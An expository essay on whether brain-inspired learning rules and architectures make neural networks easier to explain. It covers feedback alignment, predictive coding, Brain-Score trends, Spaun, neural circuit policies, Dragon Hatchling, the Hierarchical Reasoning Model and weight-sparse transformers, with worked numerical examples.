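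Suppose an engineer suspects that a tumour classifier responds to a mark that one scanner leaves in the corner of its images. She takes scans with and without tumours and makes two copies of each, one with the mark and one without. The classifier reports a tumour in 98 per cent of the tumour scans with the mark and 55 per cent of those without it. For the healthy scans, the figures are 48 per cent and 5 per cent. The mark adds 43 percentage points whether or not there is a tumour, so the classifier relies on it heavily, but it also responds to the tumours themselves. If the mark had made no difference to healthy scans, she would have concluded that it matters only in combination with signs of a tumour.

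Experiments on behaviour can also reveal the effects of a network's design. People find it harder to recognise an object when others are close to it, which psychologists call crowding. Taylor and Taylor cite work by Volokitin and colleagues, who found crowding in basic image networks but not in networks that, somewhat like the eye, treat the centre of an image differently from its edges. A researcher unaware of crowding in people might not have thought to test networks for it.

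The engineer's experiment with the mark tests only the influence she thought of, and it doesn't show how the network detects the mark. To learn that, she would have to look inside the network, and it would help to test her methods first on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording propose this for neuroscientists in light of their chip experiment, since a method that can't find the adder in a chip is unlikely to do better on a brain. Korznikov and colleagues did much the same when they tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with known features.

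## Do artificial networks work better with algorithms the brain does not use?

According to the efficiency explanation, deep networks are hard to explain because the methods that work best on digital computers are not the ones the brain uses. Whether this is right depends partly on what "best" means, because brains are far more efficient than computers in some ways and less efficient in others.

### Computation, energy and data

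On some tasks, machines are now as accurate as people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of image networks with people who had labelled photographs from ImageNet. It found that 111 of the networks, or 30 per cent, were about as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. Machines are also much faster, since one graphics processor can label thousands of photographs in a second.

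The brain learns on much less energy. It runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. David Patterson and colleagues, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), estimated that training the language model GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 370 times as much. Once trained, however, an artificial network can use less energy than the brain for the same task. A processor that draws 700 watts and labels 1,000 photographs a second uses 0.7 joules per photograph. A brain that takes half a second per photograph uses 10 joules, although some of that energy supports other functions, such as controlling posture and breathing.

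The brain has a clearer advantage in how little data it needs. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or very roughly 225 billion words, which is about two thousand times as many. These counts overstate the difference, because children also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution has prepared their brains for language. But children still learn language from far fewer words.

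Engineers mostly choose methods by how accurate they are for a given amount of computation on the hardware available. The efficiency explanation is about this kind of efficiency, so it doesn't depend on any of the brain's advantages. A brain-like method could save energy on some future chip and still be less accurate than other methods for the same amount of computation on today's hardware.

A method may also win because it suits the available chips. Conventional computers keep memory and processor apart, and according to *From Brain Models to Robotic Embodied Cognition* (Pham, D'Angiulli and colleagues, 2023), moving data between them takes a lot of time and energy. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, copy the brain by bringing the two together and communicating in brief pulses, or spikes. Most AI hardware is instead built to multiply large blocks of numbers at once, which is what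 backpropagation needs. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) calls this an example of the "hardware lottery", in which the method that best fits the available machines wins.

Conventional hardware has long prevailed over brain-like hardware. Pavone and Plebe recount three waves of enthusiasm for brain-like hardware, starting with a machine that Marvin Minsky designed in 1951, and none produced the revolution its supporters expected.

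### Why neuroscientists doubt that brains use backpropagation

The formula that backpropagation applies at each layer shows the main difficulty. Let $a_l$ be the totals that the units in layer $l$ compute before their nonlinearity $\sigma$, and let $\delta_l$ be the layer's errors, meaning the derivatives of the loss with respect to those totals. Then

$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{T}\,\delta_{l+1}\right) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

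Here $W_{l+1}$ is the table of weights from layer $l$ to the next layer. The $T$ means the table is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped, so that the same weights carry errors backward. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists item by item, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity.

Suppose a unit connects to two units in the next layer with weights of 0.5 and −2, and those units have errors of 0.1 and 0.3. The first unit's error is $0.5 \times 0.1 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.55$, multiplied by the slope of its activation function. A computer can look up the two weights in memory. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes signals mainly one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, and would have to keep their strengths equal to those of the forward connections as it learned. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

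Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, count it as one of two serious objections. The other is that backpropagation sends errors backwards without changing the activity of the units they pass through, while known feedback in the brain does change neurons' activity. They consider some other objections weaker, such as the objection that a neuron usually either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, while an artificial unit can have both positive and negative weights.

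Another common objection is that backpropagation needs a right answer for every example, and nobody labels most of what a child sees. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) lists the need for labelled input-output pairs among the differences from biological learning. This objection seems too broad, because a network can get its right answers from the data itself, as language models do when they predict the next word.

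Despite these objections, the brain may still compute something like backpropagation's error signals. It would have to do so by a different method, and researchers have proposed several.

### Two substitutes for backpropagation

A chain of two connections is enough to compare the proposals. The input is 1, the weight from the input to a hidden unit is 0.6, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output is 0.5. Without a nonlinearity, the hidden activity is 0.6 and the output is 0.3. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.7 too low. Backpropagation raises the first weight by the learning rate times $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, and the second by the learning rate times $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$.

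*Feedback alignment*, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced, replaces the transposed weights with fixed random ones:

$$\delta_l = \left(B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}\right) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

This removes the need to keep two sets of connections equal, but it seems likely to fail because random feedback can change a weight in the wrong direction. If the random feedback weight in the chain is −1, for example, the first weight falls by 0.7 times the learning rate when it should rise.

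It works anyway because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. Call the first weight $w$, the second $v$ and the feedback weight $b$. At each step, $w$ changes in proportion to $b$, and $v$ changes in proportion to $w$. If the steps are small, it follows that

$$bv - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 = \text{constant}$$

So as $w$ grows in magnitude, $bv$ has to rise, which eventually gives $v$ the same sign as $b$. In the chain, $w$ falls through zero to about −1.61 and $v$ ends at about −0.62, so their product is 1, the right answer. The output first gets worse, dropping from 0.3 to about −0.3, and then recovers.

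*Predictive coding* comes from neuroscience and works differently. Each layer's activity has a predicted value, which the network computes from the layer before. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, describe training as reducing an "energy" that adds up the squared prediction errors. In a simplified form, it is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_l \lVert z_l - f_l(z_{l-1}) \rVert^2$$

where $z_l$ is the activity of layer $l$ and $f_l(z_{l-1})$ is the prediction for it. The network first fixes the output at the right answer and lets the hidden activities settle until the energy is as low as possible. Then it adjusts the weights to lower the energy further.

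In the chain, the hidden activity settles at 0.88, which is 0.28 above its predicted value of 0.6. The output of 1 is 0.56 above its predicted value of 0.44. Each weight then changes by the error at one end of its connection times the activity at the other end, so a synapse would need only nearby information.

The settling itself is less plausible. The hidden unit stops changing when its error (0.28) equals the output's error (0.56) times the forward weight (0.5), so predictive coding in this form still needs return connections that match the forward ones in strength. Bartunov and colleagues add that any settling process is probably too slow for a brain that has to act in real time.

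*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) gets better results by nudging the output slightly towards the right answer instead of fixing it there. The resulting changes are divided by the strength of the nudge, $\beta$. The table compares the methods on the chain, leaving out the learning rate.

| Learning rule | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
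|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Feedback alignment, feedback weight −1 | −0.70 | 0.42 |
| Predictive coding, output fixed at 1 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Predictive coding, output nudged with $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.346 | 0.417 |

As the nudge gets weaker, the changes approach those of backpropagation.

### How well the substitutes perform

Bartunov and colleagues ran the first large test in 2018. They tried feedback alignment and several versions of *target propagation*, in which later layers send back the activities they should have received, rather than errors. On handwritten digits and small photographs in ten categories, some versions came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, all of these methods did very badly.

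The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5 per cent.

| Study | Learning rule | Top-5 error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bartunov and colleagues | Best version of target propagation | 94.56% |
| Bartunov and colleagues | Feedback alignment | 82.54% |
| Bartunov and colleagues | Backpropagation | 49.07% |
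| Kerjan and colleagues | Predictive coding, one settled state | 14.02% |
| Kerjan and colleagues | Predictive coding, two settled states | 13.23% |
| Kerjan and colleagues | Backpropagation | 12.20% |

Bartunov and colleagues thought it premature to conclude from the 2018 failures that target propagation could not work, although the failures looked like strong support for the efficiency explanation. Engineers had spent years finding designs that suit backpropagation, and the alternatives had no such help. The title of another paper from later that year contradicts the pessimistic conclusion: *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018).

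One obstacle was depth. If every layer shrinks its input by a tenth, a signal is about a millionth of its original size after 128 layers, and if every layer enlarges it by a tenth, the signal grows 200,000-fold. Engineers had long known how to prevent this in networks trained by backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues adapted one of their methods, which rescales each layer according to the network's width and depth, and trained predictive-coding networks of up to 128 layers. The networks reached about 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and about 89 per cent on small pictures of clothing.

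Both tasks are easy enough for much shallower networks to do well on, so the result shows that very deep predictive-coding networks can learn, but not that they can learn anything difficult. Kerjan and colleagues ran a harder test, using a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs. Its error differed from backpropagation's by only about one percentage point when any of the top five guesses counted, and by one and a half points when only the best guess counted.

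That is a large change from 2018, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Kerjan and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. To do this, a brain would have to keep the connections of many separate neurons identical, so Bartunov and colleagues left convolutional networks out of their main comparison. The best result in 2026 also required the network to settle twice, once with a nudge towards the right answer and once with a nudge away from it. Kerjan and colleagues say this is harder to justify from neuroscience than settling once.

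Methods that rely on settling can be nearly as accurate as backpropagation but less efficient. Backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas Kerjan and colleagues found that settling works best with about as many rounds as the network has layers. Innocenti and colleagues used 128 rounds for their deepest networks. On ordinary processors, these extra rounds are a good reason to prefer backpropagation. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) examines whether special hardware could remove this disadvantage.

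The largest systems still rely on backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad reviewed many kinds of network and found that designs have become much more varied while training methods have not. Even large networks that communicate in spikes usually depend on a variant of backpropagation. A spike either happens or does not, so its graph is a step with no useful slope. Engineers therefore substitute a smooth curve when they compute the derivatives. Researchers are still studying alternatives, including feedback alignment, the subject of *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026).

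The efficiency explanation is right that engineers currently do best with a learning rule that brains probably do not use in its standard form. But this does not show that the brain's own rule would do worse, because nobody knows what that rule is. Feedback alignment and predictive coding are guesses about it. Bartunov and colleagues point out that people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, so the brain must have a powerful general way of learning. The most successful guess so far does well by closely approximating backpropagation, which leaves open whether brains and machines really learn in such different ways.

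### Do better networks become less like brains?

A network could learn by a rule the brain does not use and still end up solving a problem as the brain does. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained only to recognise objects. The networks had units that responded to pictures much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which helps monkeys and people recognise objects. For several years, more accurate networks also matched these neurons better.

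Linsley and colleagues report that this trend has reversed. One of their measures comes from Brain-Score, a public ranking of models. Researchers show the same pictures to monkeys and to a network, condense the activations of a layer into fewer numbers $u_j$, and fit a linear formula that predicts a neuron's response:

$$\hat{r} = c_0 + \sum_j c_j u_j$$

The score depends on how well the formula predicts the neurons' responses to new pictures. It rose with accuracy up to the point where networks labelled about 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. At that level, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the score fell.

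They found the same pattern in recordings of neurons in monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched these neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

Their remaining measure compares which parts of a picture people and networks use to recognise an object. In an online game, players marked the parts that helped them. Linsley and colleagues correlated these marks with the networks' gradient-based saliency maps. Agreement again rose and then fell, as the more accurate networks relied on features such as background textures. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the recordings, because saliency maps can misrepresent what a network uses.

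Other researchers report that artificial networks can come to resemble the brain. In *Disentangling the factors of convergence between brains and computer vision models* (2025), Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained versions of one image network that differed in size, amount of training and type of picture. They then used a linear formula to predict human brain scans from the networks' activations. The predictions were most accurate for the largest networks, trained on the most pictures of the kind people see. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that networks are also becoming more like each other. They measured how much two networks agree on which items are most similar and found that better language models agree more with image networks, though the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

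Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to animals and another that responds much more strongly to grass, while a neuron responds only to animals.

| Photograph | Animal unit | Grass unit | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Cat on a sofa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tractor on grass | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car in a garage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

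A linear formula can predict the neuron's response perfectly by giving the grass unit zero weight. But a comparison of similarities finds no agreement, because the network's activations for the dog are closest to those for the tractor, while the neuron's response to the dog is closest to its response to the cat. If researchers first condense the two units into the single number that varies most, they keep the information about grass and discard the information about animals, so the linear formula fails too. A falling score could therefore mean that a network has lost what the neuron represents, or that it now represents other things more strongly.

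The studies also compared different things, so both could be right. Linsley and colleagues tested many kinds of network against individual neurons in monkeys, while Raugel and colleagues varied one kind of network and used scans that average over very large numbers of human neurons. Behaviour is a third point of comparison. In an earlier paper, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley's group accepted that larger networks capture many aspects of primate behaviour better even as they diverge in other ways.

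Even if Linsley and colleagues are right about divergence, it is not clear that a network must lose accuracy to resemble the brain more closely. They describe a training method called harmonization, which rewards a network for relying on the parts of a picture that people consider important. It made networks match neurons in the inferotemporal cortex better. Thomas Fel and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, reported that it also made networks more accurate. If the efficiency explanation were right, we would expect the method to make them less accurate.

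### A different algorithm need not be harder to explain

A network can use a strategy that no person would use and still be easy to explain. Linsley and colleagues call the strategies of the most accurate networks "often inscrutable", but one of their examples is a network that relies on watermarks in photographs to recognise animals, which is a very simple strategy to describe.

A brain-like learning rule would not necessarily make a network easier to explain either. By Søgaard's argument about identical networks, how hard a network is to explain depends only on its final weights, not on how it learned them. With a weak enough nudge, predictive coding changes the weights almost exactly as backpropagation does. Engineers could switch from one to the other and end up with much the same network, with outputs just as hard to explain. It would be no easier to explain how the network got its weights,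 since each change would still depend on all the changes before it.

Networks may also become easier to explain even if their algorithms don't change. Thompson points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that theories that seem unintelligible to one generation of scientists may become intelligible as scientists develop better tools and concepts.

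## Are brain-inspired models easier to explain?

The knowledge-gap and efficiency explanations both assume that people could understand a network that used the brain's method. Nobody can yet test this assumption directly for a task such as reading scans. But researchers have built many models that copy some property of nervous systems, such as wiring, layout or spikes. Several developers claim their models are easier to understand than ordinary networks.

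Claims that brain-inspired models are easier to explain are hard to judge because these models usually differ from ordinary networks in several ways at once. A controller that copies a worm's wiring is also tiny, and its size alone might make it easier to understand. Researchers who search long enough can also find a part they can plausibly label in almost any network, so an explanation is much more convincing if someone has used it to correctly predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

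### Spaun

In 2012, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo presented Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million spiking neurons in groups that correspond to parts of the brain. It takes in images of digits and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks, such as copying a digit, recalling a list and continuing a number pattern. Spaun recognised about 94 per cent of handwritten digits. The best ordinary networks at the time recognised over 99 per cent, but could do only that task.

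Most of Spaun's weights do not come from training on examples. A designer decides what quantity each group of neurons represents and what function $f$ each connection between groups computes, and a program calculates weights to match. If neuron $i$ has activity $a_i(x)$ when its group represents $x$, the program looks for numbers $d_i$, called decoders, such that

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i d_i\, a_i(x)$$

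The weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next group is then $e_j d_i$, where the encoder $e_j$ describes which values make neuron $j$ active.

Suppose a group of two neurons has activities $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Decoders of 1 and −1 recover $x$, and decoders of 1 and 1 give its absolute value. If the next group has two neurons with encoders of 1 and −1, the weights for the absolute value are 1 and 1 into the first neuron and −1 and −1 into the second. When $x$ is −0.3, the first group's activities are 0 and 0.3. The second group's are 0.3 and 0, which represent 0.3.

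A connection between two groups of hundreds of neurons has tens of thousands of weights, and nobody could tell by reading them that they compute an absolute value. Spaun's designers know what the connection computes because they chose the function. Someone who had the weights but not the design would find the function much harder to identify.

The method works only if designers already know a procedure for the task. They know one for recalling a list, but not for recognising a handwritten digit from raw pixels, so Spaun's developers trained that part of the model on images and converted it to spiking neurons. A tumour classifier would consist mostly of parts trained on images.

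### A driving controller with a worm's wiring

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues described a network that steers a car and takes its wiring pattern from the roundworm *C. elegans*. On GitHub, the developers call such networks "loosely inspired" by the worm, so the networks do not copy its circuits. Grosu, in *Neural circuit policies*, reports that the controller has 19 neurons, with 253 synapses linking 32 input features to the steering. He says it generalises better and is more robust than networks orders of magnitude larger. Yuan (2020) reports in Synced, a news site, that the complete system is 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network.

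AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani's claim that researchers can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, something he considers impossible for larger models. The claim is plausible for 19 neurons, but it comes from the developers, and outsiders might not agree on the cells' roles or be able to predict the steering from those roles.

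Size probably matters more here than the worm's wiring. Connecting every input and every neuron to every neuron would take $51 \times 19 = 969$ connections, and the wiring removes about three quarters of them. Even with all 969, the controller would be about a thousand times smaller than a network with a million weights. MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* also attributes the system's transparency to "its simplicity".

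The 32 input features come from an ordinary trained network of convolutional layers that processes the camera image. Hasani says the system responds mainly to the kerb and the horizon, but this doesn't explain how the convolutional layers turn those parts of the image into features. An explanation of the 19 neurons therefore covers only the last step of each decision.

The real worm has not been easy to explain, even though it has only 302 neurons. But the controller's task is much easier than the worm's, because it only has to output a steering command.

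### Brain-like layouts

Long nerve fibres are costly for a brain to grow and maintain. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark turned this into a training method, brain-inspired modular training, in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). They give every artificial neuron a position and add a charge for long connections to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \ell_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

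where $\ell_{ij}$ is the length of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight. From time to time, the program also swaps neurons if this makes the connections shorter. Liu and colleagues applied the method to small networks for simple tasks, such as computing formulas and classifying images, and showed that modules became visible in diagrams of the networks.

Suppose a network has a row of four inputs and, above it, a row of four hidden neurons. Inputs 1 and 2 connect only to hidden neurons 1 and 3, while inputs 3 and 4 connect only to hidden neurons 2 and 4. Every weight is 1, and a connection's length is 1 plus the number of places it moves sideways. The total penalty is $16\lambda$. If the program swaps hidden neurons 2 and 3 along with their connections, the penalty falls to $12\lambda$ and the diagram shows two separate blocks.

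The swap makes the modules easy to see but does not change the network's output or its connections. A drawing program could do the same for any sparse network after training. The penalty, however, simplifies the network itself by removing connections, especially long ones. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies the method to automated searches for circuits, where the number of remaining connections matters more than their layout.

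Brains also tend to place neurons with similar responses near each other. *TopoNets* (2025) trains image and language networks to do the same, including ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and a language model with 125 million parameters. These networks performed substantially better on their tasks than earlier networks with brain-like layouts. Neil Rathi and colleagues presented TopoLM in 2025, a language model trained to make neighbouring units respond alike. Its units form clusters that resemble those in the brain's language areas.

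These layouts help researchers study the brain and may show them where to look in a network. But a layout does not give each unit a single meaning. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its neighbours probably will too, forming a region for cats and cars. A map of the regions also does not show how the network computes one thing from another.

### Spiking networks

A spiking neuron adds up its input over time and sends a pulse, called a spike, when the total reaches a threshold. In a simple version, the neuron adds its input $I$ to a running total $u$ at every time step. If $u$ reaches 1, the neuron spikes and subtracts 1 from the total. An input of 0.8 per step produces four spikes in every five steps, and a negative input produces none. For inputs up to 1, the firing rate is therefore $\mathrm{ReLU}(I)$, a function that ordinary networks also use.

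This makes it possible to convert an ordinary network into a spiking one. The toy network that scores scan patches has hidden totals of 0.8 and −0.2 for a patch with brightness 1 and raggedness 0.5. In the spiking version, the first hidden neuron fires eight times in ten steps and the second never fires. The output neuron receives 0.5 for each spike, so it fires four times in the ten steps. Its rate of 0.4 matches the original network's score.

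The two versions compute the same thing with the same weights, so spikes alone do not make a network easier to explain. They may make it harder if the network also uses their exact timing, because an explanation then has to cover when each neuron fires as well as how often.

Engineers are mostly interested in spiking networks as a way to save energy. In 2023 Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues introduced SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with up to 216 million parameters, and estimated that it would need about 20 times fewer operations on suitable hardware. SpikeGPT still has far too many parts for anyone to follow, though fewer operations might leave less to trace.

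### Dragon Hatchling

The most ambitious claim comes from *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Pathway, which describes a language model that it calls biologically plausible and "designed for interpretability". The paper reports that versions with 10 million to 1 billion parameters rival GPT-2-type transformers of the same size on language and translation tasks. On translation, an extended variant matched the transformer at every size tested.

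Dragon Hatchling has two kinds of connection. One kind is ordinary weights, which training sets by backpropagation and which then stay fixed. The other kind, which the developers call synapses, changes while the model reads. These follow a rule from the psychologist Donald Hebb, on which a connection gets stronger when one neuron's activity leads to another's:

$$\sigma_{ij} \leftarrow \sigma_{ij} + y_i x_j$$

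If the first neuron has an activity of 0.5 and the second then has an activity of 0.8, the synapse between them grows by 0.4. Synapses act as the model's working memory, because a stronger synapse makes the first neuron activate the second more strongly later in the text. (The full model also makes older contributions fade.)

Kosowski and colleagues found a synapse that gets stronger when a text mentions a currency. It responded to both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling", which suggests that it represents more than a particular word. To test it, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. They compared each currency sentence with each politics sentence, and the synapse was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95 per cent of the 2,500 pairs, which is extremely unlikely to be chance.

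Pathway repeated this result in August 2026. Its *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) calls the result "proof of interpretability even at small scales", which is much too strong. The test covers one synapse, which the researchers chose by searching for synapses that separate sentences about a concept from other sentences. In a version with 24 million parameters, one part has 8,192 neurons and therefore about 67 million possible synapses. Finding a few with clear meanings does not show that most of them have one. The test also includes no comparison with an ordinary transformer, which might contain a neuron that separates these sentences equally well.

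Even this synapse may respond mostly to other things in ordinary text. Suppose its values for the two kinds of sentence follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between them would catch about 87 per cent of the currency sentences and wrongly flag about 13 per cent of the others. If 100 sentences out of 10,000 mention a currency, the threshold would flag 87 of those and 1,287 of the rest, so about 15 out of 16 flagged sentences would not mention a currency. The actual share could be lower, since political sentences may be unusually hard to tell apart from financial ones, but the researchers would have to test a much wider range of text to find out.

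The currency test is also purely observational, so it does not show that the model uses the synapse. Researchers could test this by changing the synapse, but that would be difficult in the version that runs on graphics processors, because it does not store synapses individually. In a model with 32,768 neurons, each layer has about 1.07 billion possible synapses but stores only about 8.4 million numbers to represent them. Different sets of synapse values can compress to the same stored numbers, and the model would then behave identically.

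The model has other properties that might make it easier to explain. Only about 5 per cent of its neurons are active at a time, although that is still about 1,600 per layer in a model with 32,768 neurons. Activity also drops when the text becomes predictable, so higher activity could show where the model has encountered something new. During training, the neurons form modules, clusters with denser connections inside them, that nobody designed. But Kosowski and colleagues do not explain what the modules do, so researchers would still need to work that out.

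Independent researchers do not appear to have tested the interpretability claims. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a version with 25.3 million parameters, but its author set out only to check that the design could be trained and used in Polish. *BDH-CQ* (2026) extends the design to visual puzzles and reports 29.5 per cent on the benchmark ARC-AGI-1 for less than a tenth of a cent per puzzle. It also sorts the model's failures by puzzle type, which helps describe the model's behaviour but does not test whether its synapses have clear meanings.

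### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers have examined another recent design much more thoroughly. Parts of the brain work at different speeds, and *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) copies this with a slow module for "abstract, deliberate reasoning" and a fast one for detailed computations. The model has only 27 million parameters. It solves puzzles such as Sudoku without writing out its reasoning, by repeatedly updating two lists of activations:

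$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + x) \qquad\qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, $z_L$ is the fast state and $z_H$ is the slow state. The fast state changes several times for each change in the slow one. After a set number of these cycles, the model reads an answer from the slow state, and it can repeat the whole process up to 16 times.

The evidence is against this fixed division of work between the modules. Such a division would give anyone trying to explain the model a good start, since they could look for the plan in one module and the details in the other.

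ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested the model on puzzles that require working out the rule behind a few coloured grids. It solved 32 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, which the testers considered impressive for its size, and 2 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. But ARC Prize found that the hierarchy made little difference compared with a transformer of similar size, and that the outer loop, which refines the answer repeatedly, contributed much more. The later Tiny Recursive Model supports this finding. It has a single network of about 7 million parameters, and ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

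These scores can also mislead readers about how such models reason. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the smaller model solved no puzzles when researchers replaced the label that identifies each puzzle with a blank or random one. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 percentage points to its score. Much of the score therefore came from something other than recursive reasoning.

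Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined what each module does. They compared the hierarchical model with several others on very hard Sudokus and found that a recurrent transformer without a hierarchy did slightly better. They then interfered with each state separately. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Stopping its updates early reduced accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, while stopping the fast state's updates barely reduced it.

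The roles changed in mazes. From the fourth step on, replacing the fast state with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 per cent, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step. The fast module therefore held most of the information about the route as it developed, even though the slow module is the one called "high-level". A trained module does not necessarily learn the role its name suggests, whereas in Spaun the functions that the designers chose determine the weights.

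Rodrigues and Kang still think the hierarchy makes the model easier to study, because researchers can interfere with the two states separately. That is a modest advantage, since researchers can also interfere with separate layers of an ordinary network.

Attempts to find meaningful features inside the states were less successful. Probes were about 88 per cent accurate at detecting whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule, but removing the directions they used had about as little effect as removing random directions. The model may still use the information, because it may store copies in other directions. Similarly, removing the 50 most strongly active sparse autoencoder features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 percentage points, compared with 3.40 for 50 random features. Some features may still matter, but their strength of activation does not identify them.

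*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) gives a more useful explanation. Ren and Liu found that the model can solve extremely hard Sudokus but sometimes fails when only one cell is blank. Its training method assumes that the state stops changing once the answer is right. On very easy puzzles, which were not in its training data, the state often kept changing and a correct answer became wrong. When Ren and Liu added easier puzzles to the training data, these failures disappeared, and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. Further changes that gave the model more and better guesses raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent.

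This explanation led to a repair that worked, which is better evidence of understanding than any label. But Ren and Liu reached the explanation by treating the two modules as one. They ignored the hierarchy because earlier experiments had shown it was not the main source of the model's performance.

Ren and Liu also concluded that the model guesses, while Rodrigues and Kang describe it as gradually refining a solution. Averaging across puzzles explains some of this disagreement. If a model solves one of ten puzzles at each step, and each puzzle's error drops from 1 to 0 when it is solved, the average error falls steadily by 0.1 per step even though no single puzzle improves gradually. Ren and Liu found that the real model's average error also fell smoothly, but the error on individual puzzles usually stayed level for a long time and then dropped to zero.

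### Sparse weights without the brain

Engineers can also make networks sparse without copying the brain. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons.

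Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models (which use nearly all their weights) that predicted code equally well. The model could still do a task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit.

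One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a quotation. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark.

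Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far and compares that with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens scores 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten scores 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. But if the nested list is 20 tokens long, its score falls to 0.1 and the circuit treats it as a simple list. Gao and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that the complete model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

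The explanation predicted a mistake that the researchers had not seen, which is strong evidence that they understood the circuit. But they chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread across neurons with other jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights and found that people could interpret a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

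Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable systems. The team has also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. One possible compromise is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other kind of mark.

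### Which properties help?

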